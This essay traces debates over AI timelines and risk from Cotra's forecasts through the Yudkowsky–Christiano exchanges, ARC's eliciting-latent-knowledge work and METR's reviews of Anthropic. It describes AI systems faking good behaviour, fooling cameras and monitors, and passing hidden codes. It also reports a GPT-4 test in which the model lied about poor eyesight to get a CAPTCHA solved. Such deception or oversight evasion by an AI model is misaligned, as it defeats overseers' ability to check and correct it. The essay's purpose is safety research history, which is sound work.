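Transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived, so her forecast can still come true. But many people in the field now expect it much sooner than she did in 2020. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) concluded that she had been right about nearly everything except the date. Companies built bigger data centres at roughly the pace she predicted, and AI improved fairly steadily as computation increased.

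Most of the error came from A, the effect of better algorithms. Cotra had assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, but training efficiency tripled each year from 2020 to 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. Image classifiers had been a poor guide because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on that task. The computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. At that rate, the trillionfold gap in the earlier example closes in about 12 years instead of 22. Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's to include AI that speeds up its own development, originally gave a median of 2043. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into it, the median moved to 2030.

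The choice of anchors mattered much less, because the high and low anchors cancelled out. Using only the anchor based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days would hardly have changed Cotra's answer. Alexander was not sure whether this was due to good design or luck. In February 2026 he noted that AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through tasks that take hours, and had almost reached tasks that take a day. By December they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

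Judging by current expectations, Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late. But he expected new methods to break the trend, and instead it continued at a faster pace. He had also argued more generally that AI would come before 2050 if either deep learning or some replacement for it worked quickly, and Alexander thought this reasoning had held up well. The earlier dates are also forecasts. One reader argued in 2025 that a median around 2050 was still reasonable for AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold, a much higher standard than matching people at most mental tasks.

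Carlsmith's forecast is harder to judge because it runs to 2070. His probabilities for the first two premises now look too low. Companies already sell AI agents that plan and act on a user's behalf, so the incentive to build such systems is obvious. Few people who expect human-level AI within a decade or two would give it only a 65% chance by 2070. Raising both probabilities to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged gives a result of about 10%, close to his revised figure. Events so far provide much less evidence about the premises on which he and Soares disagreed most, since no AI has come near causing a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power.

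### Deference to the reports

The reports at least partly changed whom people deferred to. Cotra's was more than 200 pages long, and far more people knew its median date than had worked through its model. One admirer thought it improved on other AI forecasts the way climate models improve on simply extending a temperature graph, and that all discussion of timelines should start from it. Cotra also relied on other people's judgment, for instance when she took Christiano's word for what an older study of algorithms implied.

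Yudkowsky (2025) went further in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He wrote that Open Philanthropy's bad beliefs, a median AI timeline of more than 30 years and a risk of ruin below 10%, had controlled its grants and drowned out better beliefs. He recalled its staff telling him that Cotra's and Carlsmith's views were representative and that MIRI should address them if it wanted money. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines and higher estimates of risk had directed substantial funds before ChatGPT appeared.

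In reply, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, reported that in 2017 eight people there had written down when they expected human-level AI, and that the middle of their median dates was 2034. Another respondent remembered close advisers to Open Philanthropy who expected it within 10 to 20 years. This counts against the idea that everyone close to the funder expected human-level AI around 2050, but it does not show that the people who expected it sooner controlled any money. Others defended the reports as honest attempts to work something out in public. Yudkowsky accepted that the reports were honest, but thought they underestimated how easily the opinions of friends and funders can shape a forecast.

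A reply on LessWrong suggests why the public numbers may have looked more representative than they were. The commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 at which about two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that saying so openly would convince others that AI was important to build but not that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory, and he could not describe the talk in detail. If it is accurate, some outsiders who adopted a date around 2050 out of respect for Open Philanthropy were deferring to a view that some people close to it did not hold.

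Cotra published her model as a program with adjustable settings, and Carlsmith encouraged people to replace his numbers with their own, so readers did not have to defer to either of them. Within about two years, several critics had identified Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress as a weak point, and anyone who disagreed with it could change it and see how the forecast date moved. Yudkowsky had told his readers that Cotra's dates were too late, but he gave them no comparable way to calculate a better one.

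## The public dispute over MIRI's pessimism, 2021 to 2022

Yudkowsky's reply to Cotra came out while MIRI was publishing its disagreements with other researchers. Starting in September 2021, he held long typed conversations with Christiano, Ngo, Cotra and others, and MIRI published the logs between November 2021 and March 2022. He followed them with two essays, in April and June 2022, arguing that humanity would almost certainly not survive powerful AI. Several leading researchers answered him publicly.

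### The conversations

The opening conversation, between Ngo and Yudkowsky, was about why alignment would be so hard. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, summarised Yudkowsky's side in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2022). In Yudkowsky's view, developers will keep improving AI until somebody has a system that could destroy the world. Before a careless developer destroys the world with one, someone has to use an AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system, which Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act. Both destroying the world and carrying out a pivotal act require an AI that can produce plans to change the world on a huge scale, so it must be very good at choosing actions for their consequences. Yudkowsky thought this skill would bring the dangers of instrumental convergence, whatever the AI was for.

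*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* started from the fact that AI had already met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need. If that pattern continues, people might get useful scientific work out of AI before anyone builds the kind of agent Yudkowsky described.

Christiano's main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about the years before very powerful AI. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy now grows by roughly 3% a year and doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has seen. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build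 a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. He therefore expected companies to invest heavily and use AI widely, and everyone to notice the effects before any system could take over.

Yudkowsky did not expect to see that kind of warning in the economy. He listed events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including world output doubling in four years before the world ends, someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model, and ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano was willing to bet on the fast growth, but he didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, or anyone to spend $10 trillion on one model until people had faced the danger from misaligned AI.

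Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the history of AI. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. In another with Christiano, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. He thought this result, if true, falsified Christiano's view of the most advanced work in the field. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander presented the whole dispute as a sequel to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson. The dispute matters for safety because a gradual takeoff would give researchers years of practice on weaker systems.

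### The olympiad bet and the takeoff forecasts since

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a disagreement that would soon be settled. They chose whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Because his figure was twice Christiano's, a gold medal would earn him one "bit" of credit, meaning that somebody who had trusted them equally should then trust him twice as much as Christiano. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, since he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. Christiano later agreed that such large changes in trust were unreasonable, as neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

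Yudkowsky won, as Christiano confirmed. Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 under the rules for human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access.

The result is weak evidence about takeoff. Christiano had warned beforehand that the bet tested a hunch about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a surprise there would not show that progress comes in jumps where many companies compete. One commenter thought most deep-learning researchers would have given a probability above 16%. Still, Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

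World output has not yet doubled within four years or within one, so the main forecast is still unresolved. AI has improved fairly gradually so far, as Christiano expected, even though AI companies now use their models heavily in their own research. But in April 2026 a commenter who had just spoken to Christiano reported that Christiano gave a slow takeoff, by his own definition, only a 40% chance. The comment was on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a reassessment by the LessWrong writer lc.

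Christiano could come to expect a fast takeoff in this sense without accepting MIRI's older view. Another commenter had found it implausible that an AI would improve itself to great power within days or months, before anything comparable existed, though he had never objected to fast growth itself. He thought he would have made bad predictions if he had deferred to MIRI's writing. A third replied that Yudkowsky's 2008 essay had left the speed open and only stressed preparing for the fastest cases.

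### "Death with Dignity" and "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity" on April 1, 2022, and labelled it an April Fools' post, but his later writing left little doubt that he meant it. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and suggested that people aim for a more dignified death. He measured dignity by the log odds of survival, so a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival adds one bit of dignity, even if the chance stays close to zero. He also warned readers not to adopt a hopeful assumption just because they could not see what to do without it.

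In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky (2022) gave his reasons in 43 points, which he described as a "poorly organized list of individual rants". He set a low standard for success and would accept an AI that could perform a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought alignment was possible. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he wrote, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But nobody has that textbook, and he thought people would have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system capable of killing everyone.

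Yudkowsky did not think people could avoid the danger by holding back. He estimated that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Somebody would therefore need to carry out a "pivotal act" that stopped all other developers. His usual example was destroying every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. He said he did not recommend this and was only illustrating how much power the task would need. He argued that any AI capable of such an act would be too powerful for its limits alone to make it safe.

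Much of the list is about why training would fail. Developers can't train a system by letting it kill people and then correcting it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope the good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Some problems may not show up in time. For example, a system might learn to fake good behaviour only once it is very capable. If that problem appears about midway among the problems of superintelligence, half of the others will appear even later.

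Yudkowsky expected abilities to carry over beyond training much better than goals. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but nothing corrects a wrong goal that happens to produce the right behaviour in every test. Human raters also make predictable mistakes, so a system that learns their judgments perfectly learns the mistakes too. He compared training a powerful AI to accept correction with teaching a machine arithmetic and then insisting that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The machine might repeat this in training, but whatever makes it good at arithmetic works against the exception.

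He expected little help from looking inside the system. He argued that developers who discovered a moderately powerful AI was planning murder would still not know how to build a more powerful one that wasn't. If they trained a system against a detector of bad thoughts, they would partly be training it to have bad thoughts that the detector missed. He ended by accusing the alignment field of working on problems where success came easily. He wrote that reading the list could not make somebody a core alignment researcher, because such a person would have been able to write it.

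### Christiano's reply

Later that month, Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) began with a long list of agreements. He agreed that there was a good chance AI would deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that many alignment projects avoided the main difficulties. Like Yudkowsky, he disliked the assumption that there must be hope.

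Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn little about it beforehand. He thought Yudkowsky kept conflating the two claims. He argued that researchers can build small versions of many failures, including systems that fake good behaviour. If they never solve that problem, the later ones hardly matter, and if they do, they can go on to study the others. Christiano worried more about institutions than about the science, because companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it. As lc pointed out in 2026, Yudkowsky's list had allowed for producing problems early, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would foresee all the deadly ones and reproduce them in the right form.

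Christiano also expected AI to become useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. He thought it would propose ideas, spot flaws and suggest fixes, and that by the time it could double the pace of AI research it would be speeding up alignment research too. Yudkowsky had argued that humans could not check any plan powerful enough to save the world, because an AI whose plans people fully understood would be too weak to help. Christiano replied that in almost every field, checking a result is much easier than producing one.

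He predicted that developers would train early transformative systems on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects alongside people. lc thought this described very well how companies were training and using models by 2026. It is less clear whether this helps alignment. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that companies get the best results on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming, while alignment depends on conceptual work that the models do badly. Another commenter cited recent automated safety research that he thought was stronger than any comparable work on making AI more capable. The reply was that aligning a superintelligence needs a different kind of work.

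Christiano thought no single pivotal act had to save the world. In his view, aligned AI could lower the risk by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow. He argued that a company able to destroy all the world's chips could also impose whatever political order it liked, and that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary policy was more likely to restrict dangerous AI, though it would have to be unusually successful. MIRI later called for governments to halt AI development.

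Christiano denied that safety training had to survive a single large jump from weak systems to strong ones, because developers can keep training a system as it becomes more capable. He preferred animal breeding to natural selection as an analogy. He thought that if careful breeders had selected humans for friendliness, people would probably be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, though the method might fail far beyond it. Events since 2022 fit his view better than the idea of a single jump, since each new model has been only somewhat more capable than the last. But one of lc's readers observed that danger can rise suddenly even when ability rises steadily. A company's tests might work on several models in a row and then fail on a slightly better one that has learned to fool them.

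Christiano's sharpest criticism concerned MIRI's attitude to research. He called Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, while "mostly ignorant about the current state of the field". In Christiano's view, Yudkowsky tended to conclude that research on a technique was not worth much because the technique did not solve the whole problem, without considering how later researchers might improve it. Yudkowsky had also cited MIRI's failure to find a formula for an agent that accepts being shut down. Christiano thought this showed little, because MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve. He wrote that he saw no reason to defer to Yudkowsky about what a successful plan looks like.

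He asked for forecasts that could show whether Yudkowsky's intuitions were any better than other people's. That September, Yudkowsky made one about interpretability. He created a prediction market on whether researchers would, by the end of 2026, find any useful pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been new to AI and cognitive science in 2006, and he bet the probability down to 25%.

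### What DeepMind's alignment team thought

Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated their agreement with the points on Yudkowsky's list, and Krakovna (2022) published the results in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They agreed most strongly that human ability is not a natural limit for AI, that a misaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that training a system towards a goal does not ensure that it adopts the goal. They also largely agreed that accepting correction does not come naturally to an agent that chooses actions purely for their consequences, although some thought developers could avoid building such an agent.

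They disagreed most with the idea of a pivotal act, at least as a sudden move by a small group. Most disagreed that a researcher had to come up with all the arguments alone to make progress, and one said every existing research field contradicts this idea. Most also disagreed that survival required the kind of plan Yudkowsky had in mind. They were divided on whether countries and companies could cooperate to hold off dangerous AI, whether several safety measures would fail at once after a rapid gain in ability, and whether interpretability could reveal or control a system's inner properties.

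The ratings probably overstate how much the eight respondents shared Yudkowsky's pessimism. Krakovna noted that people often agreed with a statement but not with how much risk it implied, and a single score could not separate the two. For example, two respondents mostly agreed that alignment must work on the first critical try, but called the point misleading and referred to Christiano's answer. The eight were also only part of one company's team, and Krakovna knew of no other group that had repeated the exercise.

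She later wrote that models' skill at deception had so far lagged slightly behind their usefulness for alignment, and that language models seemed surprisingly little guided by consequences, given how capable they were. Shah, who went on to lead AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there was no particularly compelling argument that AI would end up with catastrophically different goals by default, but that the possibility was plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it.

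### Should anyone defer to Yudkowsky?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, worried that newcomers to the subject were adopting Yudkowsky's fear without weighing his arguments. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk no more weight than that of any other smart person who had thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of percent, while Yudkowsky thought catastrophe nearly certain. Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky had often warned against deference.

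Garfinkel cited a set of Yudkowsky's old forecasts, which he described as cherry-picked. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would probably build an AI smarter than humans around 2008 or 2010. In the 2008 debate he imagined programmers in a basement finding a few deep insights and building an AI that could rewrite itself, while Hanson put more weight on computing power and data. By the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the probability of doom at about 50%, which Garfinkel thought was far higher than the arguments of the time could support. The basement forecast is the most relevant to present AI, and it has held up poorly, since leading systems need vast amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel noted that Hanson had also made mistakes, such as praising Cyc, a failed attempt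 to build AI from hand-written facts.

Ngo objected that anyone who says new things will have a mixed record. He argued that people with cleaner records had mostly made no big claims, and that the AI risk community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. He counted the points on which Christiano's reply agreed with Yudkowsky as part of Yudkowsky's record. Ngo also thought Yudkowsky was overconfident, but he wanted people to correct for that and then give Yudkowsky's general view of the world a lot of weight, because he thought deference was most useful for choosing which ideas to take seriously.

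Garfinkel replied that being an unusually original thinker is different from giving unusually accurate probabilities. The community had already decided to take AI risk seriously, so it now needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%. Shah explained why the number matters to a funder. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one of 10,000 possible futures, so money spent on it loses nearly all its value, whereas if the chance is below 50%, the money keeps more than half its value. Ngo answered that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's probability without his related beliefs, since he also seemed to think that spending more money on AI safety would achieve very little.

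All three treated Yudkowsky as an important source of ideas but doubted his probabilities, so they mainly disagreed about whether his ideas or those doubts should count for more. After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

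## Authorities outside the AI companies: ARC, METR and academic researchers

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. He was already running it when he wrote in 2022 that he saw no reason to defer to Yudkowsky about what a successful plan looks like. A small team at ARC tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became a separate organisation, METR. By late 2026, Anthropic had given some METR staff office space and company laptops. Meanwhile, some of the best-known academics in machine learning had begun to warn the public that AI might kill everyone.

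### The diamond in the vault

ARC introduced itself to other researchers by publishing a problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The owners can watch the diamond through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate. The AI works like this:

1. A neural network called the predictor receives the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. It predicts what the camera will show if the AI takes those actions.
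2. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgments.
3. The AI searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted footage people would approve of.

A powerful search might find a sequence of actions that lets a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it. The predicted footage would look perfect, but the predictor must in some sense have modeled the tampering to predict what the camera would show. The owners need a way to get at that information. Christiano and colleagues did not want people to depend on adding ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it.

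They proposed adding a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the right answer. For example, they might let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious.

Two very different reporters would score perfectly in this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. In the easy cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers, and nothing in the training data favours the honest one. When a clever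 plan fools the camera, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If the people labelling the training data ever make a mistake, training will favour the simulator, because it copies the mistake.

RLHF has a similar weakness because it rewards answers that people rate highly, whether or not they are true. Yudkowsky also included this weakness in his 2022 list.

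Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which that method would fail. In their main example, the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of facts linked by probabilities, but their nets differ. The three researchers admitted that no real network would be so tidy, but they thought it would be strange for a method to fail in this simple case and work in a messier one.

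This was almost as strict as MIRI's standard, which ruled out any safety measure that relied on an AI never thinking of some strategy. But Christiano and his co-authors expected to make progress. They hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either be well on the way to a solution or understand clearly why the problem was hard.

### The prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for research proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total. Thirty-two proposals won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and another 24 received $1,000 each. A proposal could win by getting past every counterexample ARC had already listed, so a prize did not mean that ARC thought the proposal would work.

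One prizewinner, Sam Marks, wanted to penalise a reporter whose answers change suddenly when the world has changed only slightly. For example, in a series of robberies, the thief might put a screen in front of the camera a little faster each time, until it goes up between two frames and nobody watching could notice. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers from one robbery to the next, but a human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC answered that the predictor might not represent similar situations in similar ways. If it stores its knowledge as something like sentences, inserting "not" barely changes the text but greatly changes the meaning, so the direct translator could be the one whose answers change suddenly.

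The most popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help another AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, in the hope that true answers would help most. ARC replied that the reporter could use its answers as a code. It might answer questions that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, in whatever way passes the most information to the other AI.

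ARC was pleased by the quality of the entries but found that most explored approaches it had already considered. It had a counterexample for each of the main families of approaches, and the problem remained open. The contest shows how quickly a new organisation could get people to work on its question. The prizewinners included Karnofsky, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and Abram Demski of MIRI. The money must have helped, but so did having a problem outsiders could read about and work on. MIRI, by contrast, had been keeping most of its new results private since 2018.

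### ARC's theory in 2026

ARC next tried a different way of detecting the theft. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, it kept the diamond example but asked whether a prediction that the diamond will be visible arises for the usual reason, which is that the diamond is there, or for some other reason. A solution would also help with deceptive models and reward hacking. But nobody has managed to turn the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and an ARC researcher wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that it is mostly on hold.

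Since 2025 ARC has had a narrower goal, which it set out in *Competing with sampling*. It wants to estimate how often a network does something catastrophic by analysing the network's weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble the tested ones. Developers normally find out how a network behaves by running it on many inputs and averaging the results, but this works badly for rare disasters. A model that does something catastrophic on one input in ten billion has about a 90% chance of passing a billion random tests.

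The ARC researcher illustrates the difference with prime numbers. Each number below 2³⁰, or about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose somebody checks 1,000 numbers at random and finds 520 even and 480 odd. Their scores total 40, so sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's kind of method starts by expecting an average of zero, because the scores behave like coin flips. Checking a number then corrects only that number's share of the total, so the estimate becomes 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. This is much closer to the true average, which is very close to zero.

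If the scores did not behave like coin flips, the estimate could be very inaccurate. ARC is betting that there would then be some explanation, which somebody could find and add to the method. It also conjectures that, for any type of network with randomly chosen weights, a method of this kind can on average do at least as well as sampling. It calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

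ARC's best result so far is a method for estimating the expected output of simple layered networks with random weights. The method calculates how each layer changes statistical summaries of the inputs, such as their average and spread. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports, from theory and experiment, that this is substantially more efficient than sampling when the layers are wide. The UK government's AI Security Institute helped fund the work.

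A network has random weights before training, so the method has not yet dealt with anything a network learns. ARC wants to watch training and record each new structure as it appears, partly because cryptographers think a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell how it works. The ARC researcher admitted that his colleagues do not fully understand any interesting example of how to use such structure. They have also spent very little time on real-world data, or on what they would align a system to if everything else worked.

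Christiano left to work on AI safety for the US government and came back to run ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he divided its plan into two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%, and thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If ARC is going to fail, he sees a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

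Christiano regards ARC's work as a backup. He guesses there is a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. One commenter objected that today's models already aren't aligned, so it made no sense to say present methods might continue to work. Christiano answered that by "break down" he meant that nobody could get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He conceded that a main argument against working on something like ARC is that existing methods may well be good enough in principle, and that people could still lose control by applying them badly.

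ARC's mathematics has much in common with MIRI's. Like logical induction, ARC's methods treat mathematical facts that nobody has worked out yet as uncertain and estimate them. But MIRI studied ideal reasoners and hoped somebody would build AI on a more transparent basis, while ARC starts with the networks that gradient descent produces and tries to explain them. ARC's claims are also easier to test, because anyone can compare its estimates with sampling on an actual network, whereas logical induction's guarantees apply only in the long run.

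Christiano now sounds a lot like Soares on the need to understand neural networks. He wrote that the root of the alignment problem is that nobody understands why they work, and that in 2016 he had underrated scientific understanding. He still thinks people may be able to gain that understanding without replacing gradient descent, which MIRI tried and failed to do.

### From ARC's evaluation team to METR

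METR was originally called ARC Evals, according to its profile of Christiano. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee, led the group, which became independent in late 2023. Christiano was on its board for a time but no longer has any connection with it.

The team became widely known for testing OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. It checked whether the model could gather resources and copy itself to new computers, and found that it could not. But in one test the model, with some human help, got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker jokingly asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model falsely claimed to have poor eyesight.

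METR published its most influential measurement in March 2025. Its researchers timed skilled people on mostly software tasks, then estimated how long a task, in human working time, each AI model could complete with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The result soon became a standard reference in arguments about timelines, much as Cotra's report had been, but METR measured what models could already do, while Cotra's report compared them with brains. Cotra has since joined METR.

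METR also judges the AI companies' arguments that their models are safe. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on whether AI agents working inside the companies might escape control. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

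Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), from August, rested its case about misalignment on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's answer, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on October 20. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was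 weaker than outsiders would suppose.

If METR is right about the reason, the reassurance will not last, because the next models will be more capable. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to cut anything or block publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

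METR saw much more material for its second review, published on November 5, which covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarised METR's accompanying study in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that AI abilities were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

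Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's publication surprised anyone, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things for some time, and Anthropic had recently estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Yet by his account many people shortened their timelines only after METR published. They had evidently discounted what the companies said about themselves but believed METR. METR now had the kind of authority over forecasts that Yudkowsky, and later Open Philanthropy, had once had.

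### Evaluators inside the companies

METR got its closer view through an agreement that Anthropic announced on October 15. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it wanted to be accountable to the public but could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. It would therefore let outsiders examine this material and report their conclusions. It wanted evaluators who understood how tests of AI models can go wrong and held no shares in the company.

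Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how Anthropic designs its models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News's summary of a TechCrunch report.

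METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans two lower levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest need the company's permission to publish anything. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, started at the lowest level. Reuters reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a great deal of control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

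According to UA.News, OpenAI has promised to do something similar. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations.

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, whereas a bank can't choose its state inspector. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers what METR may see and publish, but not whether Anthropic may release a model. Some of the findings that most affected METR's conclusions in November were redacted from the public version, including, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

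The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls Christiano's former employer OpenAI, has also appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security. He still advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he takes no part in any model evaluations or in anything that concerns OpenAI.

### Hinton, Bengio and the universities

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave the case for worrying about AI the support of people who had helped invent the technology, which MIRI never had. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hinton left Google in May to speak freely about AI's dangers. He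 told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but that he no longer thought so.

Both men have argued that almost any aim would give an AI a reason to seek control. Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been explaining this idea, called instrumental convergence, for 15 years. Anyone who still dismissed it as an idea from an internet forum now had to disagree with two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. Some people did disagree, including LeCun, who was then at Meta and thought such fears were badly overblown.

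At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement was easy to agree on because it left out how likely extinction was, how it might happen and what anyone should do, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it alongside someone who put it at 50%. The signatures were good evidence that the subject had become respectable, but not that the signatories accepted MIRI's reasoning.

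After a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, governments commissioned a more thorough assessment, which became the *International AI Safety Report*, with Bengio as chair. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. Nearly 100 experts contributed, and 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The report treated loss of control as one risk among many, along with fraud, cyberattacks, biological weapons and unemployment. It found broad agreement that the AI of the time was not capable of escaping human control, but great disagreement about how likely this was in the following years. It made no policy recommendations. A second edition followed in February 2026.

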